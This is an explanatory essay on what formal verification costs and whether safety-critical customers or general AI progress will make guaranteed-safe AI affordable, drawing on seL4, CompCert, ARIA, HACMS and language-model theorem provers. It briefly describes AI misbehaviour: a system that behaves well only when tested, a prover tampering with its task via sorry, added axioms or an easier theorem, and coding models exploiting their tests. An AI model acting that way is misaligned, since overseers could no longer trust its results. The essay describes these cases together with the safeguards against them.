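# AI theorem proving or safety-critical customers: what will make formal verification cheap enough for guaranteed-safe AI?

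## What a formal proof costs and why guaranteed-safe AI needs it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers, whereas testing shows only how the system behaved in the cases somebody tried. Researchers have formally verified systems such as an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack, but most software has no such proof. Even engineers who build medical devices and aircraft seldom use these methods, as Kleppmann noted in *Prediction* (2025), because the proofs take so much expert labour.

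The expense matters to AI safety because of a proposal called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers deploy an AI system together with a checkable argument that the harm it does stays within a stated bound. The strongest form of this argument is a formal proof, so whether anybody could afford to build guaranteed-safe AI depends largely on the price of formal verification.

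### A proof about a very small program

A program can find the largest number in a non-empty list by storing the first entry and then checking the rest in order. Whenever an entry is larger than the stored number, the program stores that entry instead. At the end of the list, it returns the stored number.

A specification is the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a list x₁, …, xₙ and a returned number r, the specification here has two clauses:

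r ≥ xᵢ for every i, and r = xᵢ for some i.

The second clause is easy to forget. Without it, a useless program that ignored the list and always returned the largest number the machine can store would meet the specification, and one could write a valid proof that it did.

Proving the original program correct requires a loop invariant, a statement that appears in neither the program nor the specification: after the program has checked the first k entries, the stored number is one of those entries and is at least as large as each of them. This holds for k = 1, when the program has just stored the first entry. Suppose it holds for some k. If the next entry is larger than the stored number, it is also larger than every earlier entry, and the program stores it. If the next entry is not larger, the program keeps the stored number, which is at least as large as the new entry too. The invariant therefore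 holds for k + 1. Once k reaches n, the invariant is the same as the specification, so this short argument proves the program correct for lists of every length.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are programs in which people write arguments like this one in a formal language. Each is built around a small, trusted proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Checking a proof takes no ingenuity. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that the object is a needle. They estimate that an adequate checker takes a few hundred lines of code.

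Finding the proof is hard because somebody has to think of the invariant. The list program leaves almost no choice of invariant, but a large program needs many that depend on one another. The work cannot be fully automated, because no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. Turing and Church showed this in the 1930s, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts. People therefore search for proofs with partial automation. Language-model provers are attractive for this search because the checker rejects bad proofs, so the searcher need not be reliable. In these systems, a language model serves as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates", in the words of *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The same article warns that a checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

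### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The effort needed for a formal proof is usually judged against two projects from the 2000s. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal version of the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, where a single bug can do arbitrary damage. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof that the kernel's C code always follows its specification. Designing and writing the kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years and, with its libraries, ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of labour for each line of code.

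According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines and left out the code that starts the machine. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that another project could reuse. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including the work of building the kernel. That total is twice what a standard estimating tool gives for building such a kernel with no assurance. The team had just spent years learning how to do this work, so a new team would presumably need more time.

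*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost of the kernel and its proof at $362 per line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria security certification. (The 2009 paper gave the EAL6 figure as $10,000, which the later paper corrects as a typo.) On these numbers, verified software was already cheaper than conventional high-assurance software but still more expensive than ordinary software. The team thought that halving the verification cost once more would make it competitive everywhere, at least for systems of that size, and expected automation to achieve this soon. Eleven years later, Kleppmann wrote that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is still lower than the cost of proving them absent, which he attributed partly to users, rather than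 developers, bearing the cost of the bugs.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into processor instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what the source program does. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy put the compiler and its proof at 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years of work. The correctness proof takes up 76% of those lines, the compiler's algorithms 14% and the definitions of the programming languages 10%. That is between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler, a much lower ratio than seL4's, though Leroy wrote his compiler inside the proof assistant, while the seL4 team had to reason about hand-optimised C. By 2011, according to Leroy's talk *Verifying a compiler*, the totals had grown to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years.

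Leroy also reduced the amount he had to prove by using the fact that some solutions are easier to check than to find. One stage of the compiler assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers. Two variables can't share a register if they are in use at the same time and hold different values. The best methods for making these assignments are hard to prove correct, so he left the method unverified and proved the correctness of a simple validator that checks each assignment and stops the compiler if it finds a clash. Such an assignment is a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

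Both proofs rest on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proved result to hold. In 2009 the seL4 team assumed the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware. By 2014 further proofs had removed the compiler from that list. For CompCert, Leroy lists the formal definitions of the source and target languages, the compiler's unverified stages, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running program, and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq and thinks the delicate part is whether his formal definition of C agrees with the language standard and with the way programmers use C.

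### Five costs

The person-years spent on proof are therefore only part of the cost of a verified system. That cost can be split into five parts, and some may fall without the others.

| Cost | What it pays for | In seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stating precisely what the system must and must not do | 4 person-months for the abstract specification |
| Environment | Describing mathematically what the system runs on or acts in | Some part of the 9 person-years on frameworks and tools |
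| Finding proofs | Constructing an argument that the checker accepts | 11 person-years |
| Maintenance | Repairing the proofs when the system changes | From a few days to 2 person-years per change |
| Acceptance | Convincing buyers, certifiers and regulators | No figure |

The specification appears to take negligible effort here, which is a little misleading. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification. Some only made the proof easier, but others corrected mistakes, so part of the labour in the proof row was work on the specification. A kernel's duties are also unusually well defined. For programs in general, *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) calls the cost of writing specifications the fundamental constraint on adoption. It adds that existing tools compare a program with its specification but give little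 help in judging whether the specification is right.

A kernel's environment consists of the C language and a processor, both of which people designed and documented. Even so, the seL4 team had to model the language in great detail and assumed that most of the hardware worked correctly. Chip designers face a similar task. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) distinguishes the computational difficulty of proving properties of large designs from the difficulty of writing down the properties, environmental assumptions and models. Faster proof search reduces only the computational difficulty.

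Invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the seL4 proof. The team proved over 150 of them and had to show that every kernel operation preserves each one.

This is also why maintenance can take so much work. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to re-verify. But when the developers added a single-use permission for replying to messages, they changed less than 5% of the code and broke assumptions all over the kernel. That change took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines by 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems. Much of that growth reflects new security theorems, but a later change may break any of those lines.

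The work of accepting a formal proof is the hardest to quantify. An outsider can rerun the proof checker in an afternoon, but must still decide whether the specification is right and whether the assumptions hold. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that generative AI has changed how much work it takes to produce candidate proofs, but has not by itself changed how much it takes to trust them.

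### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of assurance for AI systems, especially those whose failure could be catastrophic, because testing has limits. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only then, in which case passing more tests would prove little.

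The framework has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. The framework grades verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and formal proof is level 9. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a test procedure has a known limit on how much it has left uncovered.

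Two of their examples show how much the difficulty of each component can vary with the task. If an AI system translates programs from C into Rust, the specification requires the old and new programs to behave alike and the new one to be free of certain security flaws. The world model needs little beyond the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. This is close to the work on CompCert. If an AI system screens DNA orders, the specification must identify sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model must relate molecular structure to disease, and no proof assistant library contains such a model.

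Building the world model is an environment cost, and updating it whenever the surroundings change is a maintenance cost. The model also adds to the cost of acceptance, because people outside the project have to believe it. At level 3 of the paper's scale for world models, human experts in the field audit the whole model.

The safety specification incurs the specification cost and much of the cost of acceptance. In the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, it should encode society's criteria for tolerable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, which is a different task from a kernel team's four months of work. AI systems built on language models add a further difficulty because they take instructions in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) observes that classical formal methods are hard to apply directly to such instructions.

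The verifier adds the cost of finding proofs and redoing them for each new version of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that guarantees this strong impose "a very high burden" even for fairly simple properties of software, and hope that AI systems of limited ability can do most of the labour. But the verifier makes acceptance cheaper, because parties who distrust each other can all run the same short checker.

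They respond to the worry about expense by arguing that developers could spread it over time. Once good specifications and scalable methods exist, verifying the next AI system should cost much less than verifying the first, whereas developers who rely on thorough testing must pay for it again with each system. This seems right for the specification and the tools, but it is less clear for the proofs, given how much proof work one small change to seL4 required, unless repairing proofs also becomes cheap.

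### Market pull or general AI progress

Two forces could bring these costs down. One is market pull, in which safety-critical customers, such as rail, aviation, defence or grid operators, buy verified systems early because failures are costly enough to justify paying for proofs. Their money funds the tools and experience that make the next system cheaper. The other is general AI progress, meaning improvement in AI models that developers pursue for reasons unrelated to selling verified systems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a compact general-purpose coding model, after further training on seL4's proofs, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the project, which is a small sign of what such progress can do. The history of the two baselines favours neither force, since seL4 came out of NICTA, a research institute with Australian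 government funding, and the French national research agency supported CompCert.

The answer may differ for each of the five costs. Better models clearly help with finding proofs and probably with maintaining them, but a customer such as a railway operator knows things about specifications, environments and certifiers that no theorem prover supplies. If finding proofs is already ceasing to be the largest cost, as some now argue, then who makes it cheap matters less than it appears to.

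Even if general AI progress would make proofs cheap without help from customers, the same progress also improves AI that has no safety guarantee, which guaranteed-safe AI has to compete with. This leaves open whether early demand would still help guaranteed-safe AI compete, for instance by getting specifications, world models and routes to certification ready before proofs become cheap.

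## The case for safety-critical customers as the driver

The case for market pull starts with differences in how much buyers value a proof. An online shop loses some sales when its software fails for an hour, whereas a railway or grid operator may lose lives or hundreds of millions of pounds. Early orders from these operators pay for tools and trained people, which make later proofs cheaper. The lower price attracts buyers with somewhat less to lose, whose orders lower it further.

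Any step in this chain can fail. A buyer with much to lose may still not want proofs. In *No Safety without (Cyber-)Security!*, a post on the blog microkerneldude, Gernot Heiser of the seL4 team recalled visiting a car-testing centre whose staff were proud of the safety recalls they had triggered. When he asked how much of their testing concerned cyber-security, the answer was "nothing". There may also be too few skilled people to do the work. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. And a lower price may not attract new buyers who mainly want to release products quickly. Fisher and colleagues think that full proofs of correctness will probably always be too expensive for web-based entertainment, for example, unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them.

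### Niche markets and learning curves

Other technologies have become cheap in roughly this way. The first important buyers of solar cells were satellite builders, who would pay almost any price, followed by people who needed electricity far from a grid, and later by buyers of subsidised roof panels. In the 1990s René Kemp, Johan Schot and Remco Hoogma developed an account of such histories called strategic niche management. They argued that a new technology often needs a protected market where it does not yet have to beat the established one on price. In that market, producers learn to make it more cheaply, users find out what they want from it, and suppliers and regulators get used to it. If verified software followed this pattern, early customers would lower the costs of specification and acceptance as well as the cost of finding proofs.

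The usual model of cheaper production is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, an engineer who studied the cost of building aircraft in the 1930s. Under this law, each doubling of cumulative output lowers the cost of a unit by the same percentage. If the first unit costs C₁, the cost after x units is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b),

and the percentage saved with each doubling, the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b ≈ 0.32. For a tenfold fall in cost, the number of doublings n must satisfy 0.8ⁿ = 0.1, which gives n ≈ 10.3. Cumulative output must therefore grow by a factor of about 2^10.3, or roughly 1,300.

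The 20% is only illustrative. It is close to Wright's figure for aircraft labour and to common estimates for solar panels, but neither product has much in common with a proof. The result also depends heavily on the rate:

| Learning rate | Growth in output for a fivefold fall in cost | Growth in output for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40,000 times | 3.8 million times |
| 20% | 150 times | 1,300 times |
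| 30% | 23 times | 88 times |

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verified software costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for embedded systems. A fivefold fall would make the two cost about the same, and they thought a reduction of that size was achievable.

Nobody appears to have measured a learning rate for verified software. Klein and colleagues noted in 2017 that little effort had gone into gathering the data needed to predict what a proof will cost. They found that the labour spent on different parts of the seL4 proof rose in proportion to their length in lines. This is weak evidence against fast learning. A team that was learning fast should have spent less labour on each later line, although it might instead have learned to write shorter proofs.

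By a crude estimate, customers would have to spend about $5 billion on proofs before experience cut the cost per line to a tenth. In 2017 the main public archive of Isabelle proofs held about 1.4 million lines and the seL4 proofs another 600,000. The first seL4 proof took a person-year for every 10,000 lines, so those 2 million lines represent perhaps 200 person-years of experience. If the cost per line falls 20% each time the total number of lines doubles, people would have to write about 2.5 billion more lines to reduce it to a tenth. Allowing for the falling cost, that is about 37,000 person-years of work, or $5 billion at the seL4 project's labour costs. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because the archive contains a good deal of pure mathematics and the 20% learning rate is a guess. Aviation and energy companies could afford such a sum between them, but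 most of the benefit from each company's spending would go to others, which is a reason to expect them to spend too little.

Even a measured learning rate would not show what caused the fall in cost. If output grows at a steady rate g, so that x = e^(gt), Wright's law gives C = C₁ · e^(−bgt). Cost would follow the same curve if it fell with time because computers and algorithms were improving. Separating the effect of demand from that of general AI progress would require a case where orders rose or fell sharply while the technology kept improving at the same pace.

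### The estimate for a second kernel

The closest thing seL4 has to a learning curve is the team's estimate that a second kernel's proof would take 6 person-years, compared with 20 for the first. Reusing the existing tools accounts for 9 of the 14 person-years saved, a saving that can be made only once. The other 5 would come from a 45% reduction in kernel-specific work. Klein and colleagues expected the second kernel and its proof to cost $127 per line, about a third as much as the first.

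If every doubling in the number of verified kernels saved another 45%, about 14 kernels would be enough for a tenfold fall in cost. That seems too optimistic, since a team probably learns more from its first project than from its tenth.

The team had a good reason not to test its estimate. Klein and colleagues explained in 2017 that they had designed seL4 to be general enough for many uses, so that customers could configure it differently without anyone verifying it again. Customers can therefore also lower costs by sharing a verified component. The proof is a fixed cost, so with ten users each one's share is a tenth of the total, even if nobody gets better at writing proofs.

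Users can share a component if they all need it and can accept the same assumptions. Two grid operators could share a proof checker and perhaps large parts of a world model. But their grids differ, and each operator would need a new proof whenever it retrained its AI system.

### ARIA's 2024 thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has made the fullest statement of the customer argument for AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a programme to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether another AI system will stay within agreed limits before letting it act. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years, according to its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

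Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections. The first is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The second is that, even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. The applications strand was to answer the third, that nobody would use such systems, "as the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". To refute it, he wanted at least one organisation to keep a safeguarded AI system in production. He planned to fund two to four full teams, each in a different sector.

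The thesis lists seven criteria for a first application area, some of which describe a customer who would pay for a proof. Automation in the area should already face serious barriers because it is not reliable enough to trust. Large-scale automated control should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. There should also be an existing way of doing the job, however approximate or costly, to compare the new system with.

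The other criteria concern whether the problem is tractable. The problem should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond current practice. Scientists should already broadly understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it, and small differences in starting conditions should not overwhelm predictions. The data should be free of systematic bias, or the team should have a plan for correcting for it.

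Dalrymple's candidates, which he describes only as areas under exploration, include electricity dispatch, mobile networks, supply chains, clinical trials, medical devices, epidemics, aircraft control and weather prediction. Weather prediction is an odd choice given the criterion about starting conditions. Electricity is a good fit because balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA. A system that saved 1% of that would save £70 million a year, more than twenty times what seL4 cost to build and verify, so a customer like this could afford proofs at roughly their present price.

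Its purchases would not necessarily make proofs cheaper for anyone else, and Dalrymple did not rely on a learning curve. He assigned the search for proofs to specially trained versions of frontier AI models, and gave customers the job of supplying requirements, data and a realistic test of performance. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, he moved the first round of applications funding from last place to second, so that customers' requirements would arrive before most of the tools existed. Of the five costs, customers would help with specification, environment and acceptance, while AI would lower the cost of finding proofs.

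The criteria also limit what others could learn from early customers. They favour applications where good world models are relatively easy to build, which is sensible for a demonstration. But experience with a power grid might not help much with screening DNA orders, where much of the difficulty is building the model. Dalrymple planned to make the modelling language and the checker open source, but the teams in each sector would own their models and libraries, so other sectors would benefit from the shared tools but perhaps not from the models and libraries. ARIA changed the programme's course in 2025, before the applications strand could test most of this.

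### HACMS

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had already tested something close to the first half of the customer argument. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) paid researchers to rebuild vehicle software with formal methods, and paid a separate red team of professional hackers to attack the results. The vehicles came in pairs. In one pair, everyone in the programme could work on an open-source quadcopter, but only people connected with Boeing could apply the methods to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots.

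The red team began with six weeks of access to the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. Fisher and colleagues report that the team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could take over the quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

Three 18-month phases followed. In the first, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a restricted language that generates C code without memory errors. They proved that the vehicle drops any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and failed to break in remotely.

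In the second phase the researchers added unverified software, because few real systems can do without it. They used seL4 to isolate the critical code from a camera application running on Linux. This time the red team started with full administrative control of the Linux side. It destroyed the camera application during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a similar test on the Little Bird with two pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

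These tests are good evidence that proofs can stop attacks that matter to a customer, at least when the attacker has no physical access and the hardware works as assumed. The researchers also reduced the amount of proof they needed by concentrating on critical code and relying on the already verified seL4 kernel to contain everything else. But they did not measure whether later HACMS proofs cost less than earlier ones.

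Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military buyers would require proofs of correctness in new contracts. Companies would learn the skills needed to win those contracts, then apply those skills to civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. During the third phase, researchers studied applying their methods to ground robots, ship control systems, weapon networks and satellites. DARPA reports that people have since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that the tools have reached commercial industry, but it names only military systems.

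According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the project's success also led Congress to include a clause in a defence authorisation act directing the Department of Defense to study methods of this kind. Requiring suppliers to provide proofs would have created a market, but the clause requires only study. HACMS therefore supports the claim that a demanding customer can get a useful verified system, but so far gives little support to the claim that other customers will follow.

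### Rail and avionics

Rail has a longer commercial record. In 1998 Paris opened metro line 14, whose driverless trains depend on safety software that engineers developed with the B method. They started from an abstract specification and refined it step by step into a program, with each step producing proof goals. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, published figures in 2006 for line 14 and for a later driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport:

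| | Metro line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of program code | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof goals | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Labour on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

The labour per line of code fell by about 65% because fewer goals were left for people to prove. People were no faster at proving those goals, averaging a little over 300 a month in both projects.

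These two projects are the best evidence for the customer argument, since similar buyers ordered similar systems and the second took much less proof labour. But two projects are too few to fit a learning curve, and the computers that ran the automatic prover had improved by the second. The table also leaves out the work of writing the specifications and refinements.

The line 14 proofs took less than a person-year, while seL4's took 11 for a tenth as much code. Train-control software has a simpler structure than a kernel, and the engineers wrote it with the proofs in mind. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the type of problem, and the B method has remained largely a railway tool.

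Aviation's interest in formal methods goes back at least as far. The *Conference Report* on the 1994 COMPASS meeting on computer assurance mentions a formal requirements specification for TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. At the 1995 meeting, according to its *Conference Report*, Ricky Butler of NASA's Langley Research Center described a "growing need" for formal methods in aerospace and a programme for transferring them to industry.

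Some aviation proofs did become very cheap. In 2003 Astrée, a program French researchers had built with Airbus software in mind, automatically proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the A340 could not cause run-time errors such as dividing by zero. But this property is much weaker than correctness, because code without run-time errors could still move the wrong control surface. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues described the same trade-off across the field: automatic tools could handle enormous programs but gave the weakest guarantees, while full proofs of correctness required PhD-level expertise and reached programs of around 100,000 lines.

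Certification is another limit. CompCert, Leroy's compiler, handles the subset of C that the aviation industry uses, and the code it produces runs about twice as fast as code from the standard GCC compiler with optimisation switched off. Its first correctness proof dates from the 2000s, but in 2017 people were still working to get it certified under aviation's rules. Acceptance was evidently taking longer than the 3 person-years Leroy had needed for the compiler and its proof.

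### Whether the markets were too small

By 2017 the aerospace industry had been asking for formal methods for more than twenty years, and verified software still cost about five times as much as good ordinary software. In 2025 Kleppmann still found that few engineers used proofs of correctness, even for aircraft. So this demand did not make such proofs cheap in general, although it probably helped make certain kinds cheap in rail and aviation.

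Fisher and colleagues give four reasons why formal methods had become more practical: faster computers, better automation, more mature public tools and the growing complexity of critical systems. Only the last is a form of demand. Their example of better automation is the SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. On the same machine, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, and the best of 2011 took 40 seconds. Researchers made much of this progress while competing with one another each year, although the chip industry's demand for solvers mattered too.

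Defenders of the customer argument can reply that these markets were too fragmented to show a learning effect. Railways used B, the seL4 team used Isabelle and Leroy used Coq, and a library written for one is of little use in another. But under Wright's law, fragmentation raises costs less than it might seem. If four equal groups learn only from their own work, each is two doublings of cumulative output behind where a single group would be. At a 20% learning rate, their costs are 56% higher than a single group's. With sixteen groups, costs would be about 2.4 times as high.

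The small size of the markets is a better explanation. Fisher and colleagues could list only eight notable verified systems with code and proof sizes, and most were research prototypes. Going from one system to eight takes three doublings, which would roughly halve the cost if each doubling cut it by 20%. Nobody could see such a change in their data, because the effort ranges from half a person-year for a web browser to 13 person-years for seL4, for many reasons besides experience.

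Customers may also have spent their savings on harder proofs. Klein and colleagues found that, in the projects they studied, proof length grew with the square of the size of the statement. A customer who doubles the size of the specification because proofs have become cheaper could therefore need about four times as much proof and save nothing overall.

This reply reconciles the learning curve with the record. But if decades of orders from railways, aircraft makers and armed forces were too few to have a visible effect, a few more customers of the same kind will not make proofs ten times cheaper either. The argument needs a reason to expect many more orders this time, and frequent retraining of AI systems provides one. The software of a metro line may run for decades, whereas a grid operator might retrain its AI system every month and need a new proof each time. A handful of such customers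 could then generate more proofs in a few years than rail has in its history. People could not write proofs at that pace, so language models would have to, and the models rather than the engineers would need to improve with practice.

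## The case for general AI progress as the driver

Several researchers expect improvements in language models to make proofs cheap, even though AI companies make these improvements mostly for reasons other than selling verified software to customers such as railways. Their argument starts from the fact that a model need not be reliable when a proof checker rejects its mistakes.

### Proposing and checking a proof

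Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, introduce Lean with a theorem small enough to show how a language-model prover works step by step. If P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Suppose the model replaces the placeholder with two steps:

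```
  intro h
  exact and_reverse h
```

The first step assumes P ∧ Q and calls this assumption h. The second applies a theorem called `and_reverse`, which sounds plausible, but the model has invented it. Lean returns an error because no theorem of that name exists. The model then tries `exact h`, offering the assumption itself as the proof. Lean rejects this too, because h proves P ∧ Q rather than Q ∧ P, and displays the open goal, which is what remains to be proved together with the available assumptions:

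```
h : P ∧ Q ⊢ Q ∧ P
```

The model now writes `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, which joins the two halves of the assumption in reverse order, and Lean accepts the proof.

Current models would prove this theorem on the first attempt, but they can work on a hard one for days. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports accepted proofs that took up to 95 hours or ran to up to 7,124 lines.

The invented theorem wasted one attempt but does not appear in the finished proof. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected cost of an accepted proof is c/p, which falls as better models raise p and cheaper computing lowers c. A model that is right one time in 50 therefore costs 50 times as much per accepted proof as a model that is always right at the same price per attempt, but its accepted proofs are just as sound. Kleppmann considers proof scripts one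 of the best uses of language models for this reason. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) sums up the point as "trust is free".

In practice the attempts are not independent, because each error message helps the model with its next attempt. The feedback can be simple. *Prover Agent*, a 2025 system, gives the model its failed code and the error messages, and tells it to fix the errors. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. On 230 theorems from advanced mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved 2.6% in one attempt without tools, and 70.9% when it could run Lean, search the library and revise. Most of the difference seems to come from running Lean. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, removing the dedicated search tool made no difference, but removing both ways of running Lean cut the number of proofs from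 43 or 44 to 4.

If the model cannot tamper with the task, a wrong step does nothing worse than waste time. A model could tamper by leaving a `sorry` in the file, adding the claim as an axiom, or replacing the theorem with an easier one. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) prevents it from replacing the theorem by keeping only the proof from each submission and rebuilding the file around the original statement. Arnal and colleagues also restrict which axioms a proof may use and run a second, independent checker on every proof that Lean accepts.

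### The checker's verdict as a training reward

The proof checker's verdict can also serve as the reward for training the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. People usually have to judge the outputs or write tests for them, but a proof checker can check millions of proofs without human help.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave a proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. In each round the model attempted 256 theorems 32 times each, and training favoured attempts that scored above the average for their theorem. If Lean accepted 8 of the 32 attempts, the average was 0.25, so accepted proofs scored 0.75 above it and rejected ones 0.25 below. If Lean accepted all of them or none, every attempt scored the same, so training could not favour any of them. This is presumably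 why the team chose theorems that were difficult but that the model could solve.

For harder theorems, the team used two models. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, broke the proof into steps and wrote each as a Lean statement ending in `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. A much smaller model, specialised in Lean, then tried to supply the missing proofs. When it succeeded, the team combined them into a full proof and used that as training data.

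AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, learned more like the company's chess and Go programs. It builds a proof from tactics, which are commands such as `intro`, and searches a tree of possible tactic sequences. It loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. The main training took about 80,000 days of computing on a single Google AI chip, or 20 days on 4,000 chips. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Experts first translated the problems into Lean, and the system then spent two to three days on each one it solved, training on variants of that problem. Hubert and colleagues thought training on this scale was probably beyond most academic groups.

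General-purpose models have since overtaken both systems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 669 of 672 with no additional training. Moalla and colleagues matched AlphaProof's score on a set of solved research problems using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model, for under 30 cents a problem. Some models may have seen solutions to older problems in training, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad, which took place after the model's release.

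Companies can still include training on proofs when they train general models. Ganguly and colleagues argue that a coding model rewarded for passing tests can learn to exploit the tests, whereas a proof covers every case in the specification. A company that wants better ordinary code might therefore train its models to write proofs, even if it has no plans to sell proofs.

### From specialised provers to coding agents

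*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes how an engineer there tried theorem proving in 2025 with Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells for ordinary programming. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results. The engineer had first installed models trained specifically to prove theorems, and none helped much. They could prove individual theorems, but formalizing a theory also meant choosing its concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into smaller ones and working out why Lean had rejected something. Claude Code could attempt all of these tasks.

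*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) proposed using a general coding agent as the prover, partly because anyone could improve it by swapping in a newer model. The system, also built on Claude Code, solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. However, it needed help from other models, and for the hardest problem the team designed a procedure that split the proof among several agents.

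Moalla and colleagues later solved the same twelve problems with one model, GPT-5.2, in a simple loop like the one described above. Liu and colleagues had already used GPT-5.2 for a hint on the hardest problem, so the later result did not depend on a newer model. Moalla and colleagues see this as an example of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Across 707 benchmark problems, they found only two that a specialised procedure had solved and their loop had not.

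Some human design still matters a great deal. With the same model and budget, their loop solved 69 of 100 competition problems, while another simple loop solved 18. The weaker loop had the model rewrite the entire proof after each round of feedback, whereas theirs let it make small edits and see the result of each. But one team can do this engineering once and others can copy it, like the shared tools that early customers might have paid for.

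Specialised provers may also remain in use because they are cheaper. *AIProver* (2026) uses a general coding agent to plan the work and judge the results, and a specially trained model to write the Lean, so that it needs less of the general model's more expensive output. DeepSeek divided the work similarly in 2025.

### Translating claims into Lean

A checker needs a formal statement, but people usually state theorems and requirements in ordinary language. Autoformalization is machine translation from ordinary language into formal statements.

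Take the claim that there are infinitely many primes. The model first restates it in terms that Lean can express: for every natural number n, there is a prime p larger than n. It then looks up the library's definitions of natural numbers and primes, and writes the statement with a placeholder for the proof:

```
theorem primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p := by
  sorry
```

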